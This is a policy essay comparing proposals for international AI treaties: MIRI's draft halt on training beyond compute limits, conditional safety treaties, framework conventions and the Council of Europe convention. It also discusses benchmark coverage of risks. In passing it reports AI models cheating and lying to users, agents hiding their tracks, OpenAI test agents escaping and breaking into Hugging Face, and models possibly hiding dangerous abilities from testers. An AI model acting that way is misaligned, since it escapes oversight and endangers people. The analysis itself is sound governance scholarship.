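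One gradual incident is weak evidence that later ones will be gradual too, and agents that hid their tracks well would not have shown up in the record. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had already objected in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* to setting some risks aside as "speculative" and giving them low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor make a fair point about the numbers in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, but nobody can use unreliable numbers to show that the risk is small either. Liability gives a company good reason to prevent damage it could pay for, but a company can't pay more than it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be nobody left to sue.

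## The case for a treaty that halts work towards superintelligence

Supporters of a halt treaty think a superintelligence might kill everyone, and that regulators who supervise companies one at a time could not reliably prevent it. The fullest version of their case is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It contains a complete draft treaty with commentary on every article.

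### Why supervising companies would not be enough

The argument starts from how developers make AI models. An automated process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to say why the model made a particular choice or what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue goals that people want. MIRI thinks developers are not on track to solve it before they build superintelligence. The paper doesn't defend this view in full, but it points out that developers still fail at much easier problems. Users can trick current models into giving answers the developer tried to block, and models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to their users.

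Some people at the leading companies agree. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

This is good evidence that nobody has a reliable method, but weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone. MIRI suggests that an AI system might do this to stop people from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. The paper argues that even a 10% risk of extinction would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey it cites, 38% of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome once AI outperforms people at every task, so most thought the risk was lower. Even a 1% risk would be high,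 though. MIRI points out that the nuclear industry, among others, already takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times smaller than 10%.

Nobody knows how capable a model has to be before it becomes dangerous either. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk by the draft's lead author about an earlier version, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but can't see it, so it makes sense to brake early.

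A halt in one country would not help for long. MIRI estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. These estimates are for matching the best models at the time, and superintelligence might take much longer, but they explain why companies that fear the technology keep building it. Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, recalls in his opinion piece *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries paused too. Hunt saw no sign that the companies would manage a joint pause themselves.

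If this is right, a law like the AI Act can't be enough. The Commission can make a company test its models and write down its reasoning, but it can't make the company use a safety method that nobody has invented. It can order a model off the EU market, but a superintelligence in a Californian data centre could threaten Europeans without going on sale in Europe.

The argument doesn't count against every kind of regulation. A regulator could refuse to license any large training run until the developer proved that the result would be safe. If MIRI is right that nobody can prove this, such a licensing system would amount to a ban. The argument does apply to rules that, like the AI Act, let developers go ahead by default and apply in only one jurisdiction. But it is about superintelligence, so it has little bearing on whether the Act can make it harder for someone to grow a virus with the help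 of a current model.

MIRI also rejects the resilience strategy that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. It expects at least one new technology, possibly biological weapons, to favour attackers so heavily that defence is hopeless. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might with software, attackers could do great damage before anyone had fixed all the flaws. Anyone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that superintelligence is an incoherent idea will find this much less persuasive, because the worst technologies MIRI has in mind are ones a superintelligence would invent.

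### The council and the limits on training

Under the draft, an Executive Council would govern the treaty. Its only initial members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any decision. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. Other states could join the treaty and take part in some of the Council's discussions, but they would get a vote only if the Council admitted them, so the EU would start without one.

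The arrangement is meant to be fast. The head of the technical body could lower a compute limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, and the change would last thirty days unless the treaty's Council extended it. Under the AI Act, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU get at least three months to object to a new threshold.

The draft limits training compute at much lower levels than those the EU uses:

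| Training compute (FLOP) | Draft treaty | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval or monitoring | Normally no duties for model providers |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> | Prior approval and monitoring | Normally no duties for model providers |
| 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Prior approval and monitoring | Basic duties if the model generates language |
| 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> | Ban | Basic duties, and more if the model has high-impact capabilities |
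| Above 10<sup>25</sup> | Ban | Presumption of systemic risk |

A developer planning a training run in the monitored range would have to hand over its training code and data in advance and use only methods from an approved list. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector would have to be at the site and give written approval. These rules would cover some quite small projects. A French university would need American and Chinese approval to train a model with 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which takes about two weeks on half a million dollars' worth of chips.

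MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so its treaty limits training compute instead. MIRI set the ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP because it thought models trained with that much compute were still safe with the methods of 2025, and it wanted a margin in case the methods improved. It calls its numbers guesses. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The treaty would let people keep using those models, since anyone can download many of them and the copies can't be recovered. But nobody could train an existing model further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

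The ban would also apply to some models that are very different from chatbots. A new protein model as big as the largest version of ESM3 would probably slightly exceed the limit, although the technical body could exempt medical technology.

### Tracking the chips

A limit on training is useless if people can train in secret, so most of the draft is about computer chips. It measures computing power in H100s, Nvidia chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Anyone with connected chips that together have more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep them at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. Owners would keep their chips, but some would have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

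The number 16 follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s at a realistic but optimistic speed get through about 1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, so they reach the monitored range after

10<sup>22</sup> ÷ (1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or 7.3 days. They would need a hundred times as long, about two years, to reach the ban. Somebody could therefore train a smallish model without telling anyone, but would need a lot of patience to break the main rule. In 2025, sixteen H100s cost around $500,000, so very few individuals would own that many. When Scher gave his talk in August 2025, the draft put the limit at 8 chips.

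New chips would be easier to track than old ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of them, and Scher guesses that about three factories produce all the main processors. Under the draft, inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared site. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could also cap yearly production to prevent any country from stockpiling enough chips to leave the treaty and race ahead.

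People could go on running existing models at the declared sites. Inspectors would use cameras, measure electricity use, and rerun some of the operator's declared calculations to check that nobody was training a forbidden model. If they couldn't tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The rules are clear, but it is much less certain how well they would work against a government determined to cheat.

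Countries outside the treaty would get hardly any AI chips or machines for making them, because members would normally have to refuse to sell. Members would also need the technical body's permission to sell them any other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including the chips in ordinary smartphones. MIRI presents access to chips as a reason to join, but a government outside the treaty would probably see these restrictions as a trade embargo.

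### Limits on research

The draft also restricts research, which MIRI calls "controversial and normally a bad idea". AI improves through better methods as well as more computing power. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing power required for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If this research continued, somebody could eventually train a dangerous model on home computers, and governments would have to choose between monitoring those computers and abandoning the halt. A single discovery might also bring several years' worth of progress. By the same estimates, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone reduced the computing power required by a factor of 7.2.

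The restrictions would cover research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Scientists could not publish or teach the banned research. They could still work on AI for a particular purpose, such as diagnosing disease, as long as the work did not make AI more capable in general.

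American and Chinese officials would check on research by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total, and that a few hundred people matter most. Governments could also pay former AI researchers to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet nuclear scientists after 1994. Scher still calls the check on research one of the plan's weak points. A few people with a new idea and ordinary computers are much harder to detect than a data centre.

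### Enforcement

A state that suspected another of cheating would first ask it for an explanation. The suspected state would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The Council could then order an inspection, and the state would have to give inspectors access to the site within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could demand that the state give up chips, or call for sanctions.

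The Council can order an inspection only by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. MIRI partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and letting states act without the Council's approval as a last resort. If a state had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The Council would review the action afterwards, and members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate strike.

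The draft allows such strikes against countries that never joined, but a treaty can't take away a country's rights without its consent. MIRI relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but lawyers have long disagreed about whether that right allows a first strike. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters as it left and could still face a strike later.

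### A training run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. In the data centre from the earlier examples, with its 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, the run would take

5 × 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>18</sup>) = 12.5 million seconds,

or about 145 days.

The run uses five times the compute at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. If the company intends to sell the model in the EU, it has the same duties as the company in the earlier 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP example. It must notify the Commission and deal with the risks, but it can train and release the model without anyone's permission.

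Under MIRI's draft, the same run is fifty times over the limit, and the company's own government would have to forbid it. The company could not avoid the ban by promising good safeguards, keeping the model in-house or working only for the army, which are the cases where the AI Act is weakest. The only legal route would be a special exemption, which the United States or China could veto.

If the company started anyway, the draft would presume that it was trying to build superintelligence. The run would pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after

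10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>18</sup>) = 250,000 seconds,

which is less than three days. Inspectors at a declared site should notice before then. If the company used a secret site and its government protected it, another state's complaint might not get an answer for five days, by which time the run would already have broken the limit. It would still be only about 3.5% complete, though, so other governments would have months to stop it if they knew about it.

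The treaty and the Act could coexist. The treaty would ban new models of this size, while the Act would still apply to large models already in use and to smaller ones with dangerous abilities. MIRI's treaty would also depend on national laws to bind companies, and its commentary cites the Act's whistleblower protections as a precedent for the treaty's own.

### How long the halt would last

MIRI expects the halt to last for decades, mainly because nobody knows how hard alignment is. It accepts that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but wants a treaty that can last longer if necessary. Governments could end the halt early. They would probably also want years to deal with problems that alignment doesn't solve, such as mass unemployment and the power that superintelligence would give to whoever controlled it.

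Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. MIRI thinks this might work if the companies had a detailed plan and were far more careful than they are now. But the first systems might not be good enough to solve alignment quickly, and better ones would be more dangerous to use. People would also have to trust the work of systems that nobody yet knew how to align.

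The draft sets no end date for its restrictions, but MIRI suggests some conditions for lifting them. Alignment researchers would need a record of success over many years and broad agreement that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, internationally monitored project would develop the superintelligence. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier and much shorter draft, has a simpler test, which would let a new international agency lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build and run superintelligence safely.

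Both tests would be hard to meet during the halt. Researchers could study existing models and train small ones, but MIRI expects the hardest alignment problems to appear only in far more capable systems, and evidence from weak systems seems unlikely to convince anyone who believes that. The United States and China would also both have to agree to relax the limits, so either could prolong the halt indefinitely. A government that was ahead when the halt began might want to end it sooner than one that was behind.

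MIRI doesn't expect governments to agree to all this at once, and Appendix C of its paper sketches a route in six stages:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also start tracking chips and sharing information.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about their most important AI systems once a year, and give notice of very large training runs.
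3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments work on alignment and the other problems.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

MIRI calls this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The first two stages would be worthwhile even if the rest never happened, because they would make each government less likely to mistake the other's progress for preparations to attack.

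Delay would also make the treaty harder to write. The draft concentrates on training because MIRI judged in August 2025 that existing models could not speed up AI research much by themselves. If developers train a model that can, inspectors will have to monitor how people use models as well as what they train, which MIRI says might become impossible. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that existing models are already dangerous at hacking, whether or not they can speed up AI research. Agents that OpenAI was running in a test did the damage, and a limit on new training would not have prevented it.

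### The costs that MIRI concedes

MIRI admits that its treaty would have major drawbacks. People would lose whatever benefits better AI would have brought. The United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections might leak commercial and military secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Scher contrasts the treaty with the international ban on gases that destroy the ozone layer. The market for those gases was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion when he spoke. AI investors clearly have far more to lose, even though the two figures measure different things.

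MIRI also concedes that a government could abuse the power to monitor data centres and researchers, but it argues that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might end up with more power than any government. This argument is in tension with the rest of MIRI's case, since a superintelligence can make somebody a dictator only if somebody can control it. MIRI could fairly say that either outcome would be terrible and nobody knows which to expect. But someone nearly certain that alignment will fail can't give much weight to the danger of a company's dictatorship.

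### Earlier and simpler calls for a ban

Andrea Miotti wrote the 2023 draft while he was at the AI company Conjecture. Like MIRI's, it bans AI models above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but it leaves national governments to regulate smaller models above 10<sup>21</sup>. Member states would review the limits every year in Geneva and negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce them. The draft doesn't ban research, so the limits would have to keep falling as methods improved. It is stricter than MIRI's in one respect: it forbids people to own or use a model above the upper limit, which would outlaw models that millions of people use today.

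A much less detailed public statement, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. The signatories include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. People with such different politics can sign the statement partly because it doesn't mention chip inspections or air strikes. Asia Times describes the signatories as mostly Western and contrasts their concerns with the debate in China, whose government would have a veto under MIRI's draft.

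Miotti now runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban. In June 2026, he repeated his call for a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in the online magazine Persuasion. He argues there that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. In September, after the summer's incidents, his *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning. That month, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom, and two American legislators announced one for the United States. Both bills also seek an international ban.

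Miotti wants to ban only superintelligence and let other AI development continue. That sounds much less restrictive than MIRI's treaty, but a law would still have to define where superintelligence begins. He describes it as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and nobody could control. A company could truthfully say that its next model didn't fit that description, even if the one after that might. MIRI avoids this problem by banning large training runs whatever they produce, which is why its treaty restricts so much more.

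Miotti's further claim that merely slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat" goes too far, because a slower pace would give alignment researchers more time. Even MIRI thinks a five-year pause might help a great deal. If so, governments that won't accept an open-ended ban could still benefit from a more limited agreement.

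## The case for a conditional treaty or a framework convention

A government that doubts superintelligence is coming has little reason to accept an open-ended ban on it. It might still promise to stop a project that independent testers found too dangerous. A conditional treaty would make that promise binding. States would create the testing bodies now and agree on which findings would trigger a halt, and developers could continue unless testers reported such findings. A framework convention would require even less at the start, because it leaves detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. Governments could combine the two by putting the conditional halt in a protocol.

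### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and outlined their own treaty. Two of the three work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit.

The proposed treaty, like the AI Act, starts with a compute threshold. For models above it, auditors would examine the model, its security and the company that makes it. Government AI safety institutes, such as Britain's, would test the model during development, with access to its inner workings and at intervals the institutes had approved. Accredited private firms could check security and governance, including whether the company has a "safety culture". That term comes from the nuclear industry, where international inspectors visit plants, read documents and interview staff to find out how seriously people take safety.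 Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power each customer uses.

If the institutes decided a model posed an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse or loss of control, the states in the treaty would have to make sure its development paused. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The treaty would give that decision to public officials, who could stop training as well as sale. It would ideally cover military models too, and unlike several earlier proposals, it has no exemption for an international laboratory.

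The earlier example of a training run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP shows how this might work. The AI Act lets the run go ahead and MIRI's draft forbids it. Under the conditional treaty it would start, and the institute might test the half-trained model every 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds. In that time the data centre gets through

(4 × 10<sup>18</sup>) × (2.6 million) ≈ 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP,

so the model would receive as much training between two tests as the AI Act's whole threshold for systemic risk. Suppose the test on day 90 showed that the model could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. The developer would have to stop, with about 62% of the run complete. It would still have the model as it stood on day 90, so the pause would protect people only if nobody stole or used that version. This is a good reason to audit security as well as the model.

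The proposal leaves some important details open. The pause applies to the model that failed, so a rival with a similar model could presumably continue until an institute judged that one too. Scholefield and colleagues also don't say what happens if the institutes disagree. Because the work requires security clearance, an institute may be able to examine in depth only the models developed in its own country, and the others would then have to accept its results. The United States and China would in effect each judge their own companies' models, and either government might be tempted to find them acceptable. China also has no official national institute, although researchers have identified five organisations that do similar work between them.

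### What the proposals since 2023 agree on

Most of the proposals in the review use a training compute threshold to decide which models to regulate, because officials can count chips much more easily than they can judge the quality of training data. They also generally accept that governments must revise the threshold regularly, and one pair of researchers suggested doing so as often as every couple of months.

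There is much less agreement about where to put it:

| Proposal or law | Training compute at which the main duties begin (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Bilge's treaty | 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Trager and colleagues' certification scheme | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| PauseAI's treaty | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| AI Act (presumption of systemic risk) | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| President Biden's executive order, since revoked | 10<sup>26</sup> |
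| California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed | 10<sup>26</sup> |

The data centre in the example would reach the lowest of these thresholds in about four minutes and the highest in about 290 days. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory may build models. Bilge adds a third, at 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, above which nobody may build them. Scholefield and colleagues leave the figure to the institutes. This is technically sensible, but it postpones an argument that governments would certainly have.

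Researchers also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous before anyone agrees to a pause. He therefore wants tests that would persuade a sceptic, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil think the developer should have to show that its model is safe, as companies do in other dangerous industries. They concede that nobody can yet provide the ideal proof, which would explain how the model reaches its conclusions.

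This dispute matters more than the threshold because it decides what happens when nobody is sure whether a model is dangerous. If officials must prove danger, developers can go ahead in uncertain cases, much as they can under the AI Act, whereas if developers must prove safety, they have to stop. Since every very capable model is uncertain, the second rule could turn the treaty into a halt in practice. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty could support either rule, so negotiators would have to choose. It calls for the institutes to be "convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but it requires a pause only if they determine that the model does pose one.

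A numerical limit might help define "unacceptable" risk. The institutes could ask developers for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level. The American nuclear regulator, for example, has a goal of less than one chance in 10,000 a year of damage to a reactor's core. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model yet, so for now deciding which risks are unacceptable would depend heavily on officials' judgement.

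The last big disagreement is whether to have a treaty at all. Some researchers in the review think ratification would take too long, given the rivalry between the United States and China, and would instead strengthen the existing mix of summits, technical standards and voluntary declarations. Trager and colleagues suggest a middle option, in which an international body certifies countries that meet its standards, and certified countries restrict trade in AI products with countries that aren't certified. Scholefield and colleagues still prefer a treaty because the possible harm is so severe and would cross borders. They are probably right that voluntary declarations can't make a company abandon an expensive training run, although a declaration could help governments agree on what to test.

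### A convention first and protocols later

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas argue for a framework convention on AI. Such a convention usually sets objectives, creates broad duties and establishes a regular conference of the parties. The duties are binding even when vague. For instance, the convention might require states to "take measures" against the risks of advanced AI, and a later protocol could specify which tests to run.

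Starting with a vague framework convention could avoid two rival treaties. Villalobos and Maas imagine the United States and its allies agreeing on model safety in a way that protects their lead, while China and countries in the Global South agree on sharing the benefits. A single convention could cover both subjects. It would also give governments time to learn. States rarely manage to amend a treaty once it is in force, so a detailed agreement written in a hurry could lock in the wrong rules for decades. For example, a treaty written in 2023 around training compute alone might already need changes.

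If a convention's duties are vague, however, some governments will do only the minimum. A vague convention can also become what scholars call an "empty institution", with meetings and a secretariat but no power to change anything. The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück argues that states choose a framework convention because they are already deadlocked, so there is little reason to expect the protocols to be easy to agree on.

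Villalobos and Maas accept much of this and recommend a hybrid. The convention would contain precise duties and inspections wherever states already agree, and leave the rest for later. It would list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and reward compliance with access to markets or technology. Similarly, the Basel Convention on hazardous waste set detailed rules for moving waste across borders and left liability to a protocol.

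They are optimistic about how much states already agree on. They suggest that the convention could ban highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods or might be misaligned. As evidence of common ground, they cite resolutions in which UN members supported "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but almost any government can support that without banning anything. Depending on how negotiators defined long-term planning, the ban might cover AI agents that companies already sell. A hybrid with this ban would be close to a halt treaty, and getting states to sign it would be just as hard.

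### Ozone and climate

The best precedent for a framework convention is the protection of the ozone layer. States adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, and it required little more than research and general "measures". In 1987 they agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limited the gases that deplete ozone. The protocol took effect in January 1989, less than four months after the convention did.

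Climate negotiators followed the same pattern with much worse results. The UN's climate convention took effect in 1994, the Kyoto Protocol in 2005 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. Villalobos and Maas cite research that attributes the delay in cutting emissions at least partly to the convention's lack of concrete duties. The biodiversity convention's two main protocols were also slow, taking effect 10 and 21 years after the convention did.

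If states signed an AI convention in January 2027 and moved as fast as they did on ozone, a protocol with real limits would take effect in late 2030. If they moved at the pace of the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol, it would take effect in late 2039. Even 2030 may be too late if superintelligence arrives within a few years, though it would be soon enough if superintelligence arrives in the 2040s. Rules on today's biological and cyber risks could still be useful in 2030.

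AI resembles the ozone problem in one helpful way, which is that a few companies make most of the advanced chips, just as a few made most of the harmful gases. But the ozone negotiators also had clear physical evidence of damage, and industry could develop substitutes for the gases. There is no obvious substitute for a more capable AI model, and far more money is at stake, as MIRI's lead author pointed out. In those respects AI looks more like fossil fuels.

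The Montreal Protocol also has two features that AI negotiators could copy. It restricts trade in the gases it controls with countries outside it, which gave governments a reason to join. Its parties can also vote by a large majority to tighten the limits on gases it already covers, without every country ratifying the change. A compute threshold would need a similar procedure, because it would be out of date long before national parliaments had approved a new one. The trade rule fits fairly well with a study cited by Scholefield and colleagues, which found that most treaties fail to achieve their aims, and that they do better when they concern trade or finance and contain a way to enforce them.

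### The Council of Europe's convention

The one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, is titled a framework convention. Each party must make sure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. The treaty sets general principles such as transparency, accountability and reliability. People whose rights an AI system seriously affects must have a way to complain. Article 16 requires governments to identify and reduce AI's risks to rights and democracy, and to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

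Those duties have large exceptions. The treaty excludes national defence entirely. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law. It also exempts research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, they may well have put other people's data at risk. Because of that condition, the convention might cover such a test more easily than the AI Act does.

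For private companies, each government can choose between applying the convention's own duties and taking "other appropriate measures". Governments have a lot of freedom to decide how to address the risks companies create, but they must do something about them, so Villalobos and Maas slightly overstate the point when they call this an exception for private actors.

By September 2026, the convention had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, so it was not yet in force. It needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, which the EU is not. A two-year wait is not unusually long for a treaty, but this one requires far less of its parties than the ozone protocol did.

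Within the EU, the AI Act implements the convention's requirements for companies. An AI developer in Paris must follow the Act's rules on testing and incident reports, and the convention adds no tests of its own. The Act is also much more specific than the convention about the most capable models. The convention therefore does little to make Europeans safer from those models, though it could matter in countries without such a law.

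The treaty does not address extinction risk, mainly because its drafters wanted to protect people from governments and companies that use AI to watch, judge or exclude them. It has no compute threshold and no inspectors, and it gives nobody the power to stop a training run. Villalobos and Maas add that it focuses less on the risks of advanced models and mostly repeats duties that states already had.

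Someone could reply that extinction would violate everyone's right to life. Silja Vöneky, a professor of international law in Freiburg, makes a similar argument about human rights law in general. In Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, she says states have a duty to protect life as well as not to take it, so they must reduce massive risks even when the probability is low or unclear. If she is right, a party to the convention can't ignore the danger. But the duty includes no rule on which model to stop or when, and Vöneky herself wants new treaties.

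Membership is another obstacle. States that did not help negotiate the convention can join only if every existing party agrees. Many of these states may not want to join, since governments dislike signing texts that others wrote. India still had not joined the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime when Villalobos and Maas wrote, and Brazil joined only in 2022. Villalobos and Maas therefore want a new convention, open to all, instead of protocols to this one. China, whose participation every treaty on extreme risk seems to need, would find a separate convention easier to accept.

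### What lawyers can do with existing law

International law already applies to AI to some extent. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that warnings from technology companies' leaders demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Koh, formerly the chief lawyer of the US State Department, has worked without a new treaty before. During the COVID-19 pandemic he helped form the Oxford Process, a group of lawyers who write public statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations against hospitals, elections and other targets. More than 100 experts signed each of several statements. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, Koh said the lawyers decided to do the work themselves because the official groups had reached a stalemate. The group also plans to cover AI.

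It is fairly clear that a state may not use AI agents to cause physical damage in another country or to interfere in its elections, as an article on the legal site Just Security explains. The article says states also arguably have a duty of due diligence, which means taking reasonable care over the agents that people develop and use on their territory. Suppose an agent escapes from a company's test in one country and shuts down a hospital in another. If the first country had no rules on testing and had ignored earlier escapes, it might have broken the law even though no official ordered the attack.

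Unlike any treaty, a duty like this could bind states that refuse to sign. Statements by respected lawyers could also spell out what reasonable care involves, and another article on Just Security suggests that due diligence standards may inform what people expect of companies as well as states. But the statements aren't binding, and a government could deny that the duty exists or say that it had been careful enough. Vöneky points out that the law on liability is also unfinished. If an AI model kills people across a border, it isn't settled whether the company, the state or both must pay. Nobody could sue after human extinction, the risk that worries MIRI most, so existing law is more helpful for incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

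### Whether the trigger would come too late

Supporters of a halt object that a conditional treaty would stop development only after a danger had been proven, which may be too late. A model might gain a dangerous ability between two tests, or hide it during them. Officials would then need time to agree on what they had found, and the government would have to stop one of its most valuable companies while that company's experts disputed the result. A late pause could still prevent many deaths if the model helps someone make a weapon, but it would not prevent any harm from a superintelligence that had already escaped control.

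The usual argument for a weaker pact is that governments are more likely to sign it. This has some merit, because governments disagree about the danger itself. A minister who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can sign a conditional treaty expecting that its trigger will never be met, while one who fears superintelligence can sign expecting that it will. Neither could persuade the other to sign a permanent ban or a promise to do nothing. Their disagreement would return at the first alarming test result, but by then they would have inspectors and a rule for who decides.

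Recent experience gives both sides some support. In 2025, campaigners asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer may cross (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*). In October 2026, Lee, a law professor in Seoul, still thought a comprehensive agreement could take years (*Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, 2026). Lee sees emergency safeguards such as the new US–China hotline as perhaps the minimum that states can agree on now. This suggests that modest steps are easier, but it doesn't show that they lead to bigger ones.

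The conditional treaty may also be more demanding than its supporters hope. It needs the United States and China to take part. To enforce a pause, officials would have to find large data centres, track chips and inspect sites, much as they would under a halt. Vöneky offers the Antarctic Treaty as a precedent, because rival powers agreed to keep the continent peaceful and to allow unannounced inspections of their research stations. But those states gave up little of military or commercial value, and AI companies have far more to hide.

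Negotiators could make a late trigger less likely by requiring a pause whenever the institutes were unsure, or by setting a compute limit that nobody could exceed without the institutes' approval. Either change would answer much of MIRI's objection, but the treaty would lose some of the governments that had agreed to sign because they expected never to have to stop.

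## Whether dangerous capabilities can be recognised in time

A trigger only helps if somebody notices a dangerous capability before it does harm. The AI Act relies on the developer to notice first, and the AI Office can check its work. A conditional treaty would rely on a government institute. MIRI thinks nobody can spot such capabilities reliably, so its halt treaty would ban training runs above a compute limit. Either approach could fail, because testers may miss a dangerous capability and a compute limit that is sensible today may be useless in a few years.

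### What the standard tests cover

Developers usually compare models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how many of the 194,955 questions in six benchmarks relate to the risks in the EU's Code of Practice. Five of the benchmarks appear in documents published by big developers such as OpenAI and Google. The sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, is a newer set of very hard questions by experts, which the researchers added to see whether it fitted the Code better.

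Prandi and colleagues counted 13 model capabilities in the Code, such as evading human oversight, and 9 tendencies, such as making things up. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and three AI models then labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, so Prandi and colleagues used it to label the whole collection of questions. It scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Those scores are good for such a subjective task, though they leave room for mistakes.

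Finally, the team decided which capabilities and tendencies contribute to each of the Code's four risks, and added up the questions:

| Risk in the Code | Matching questions | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

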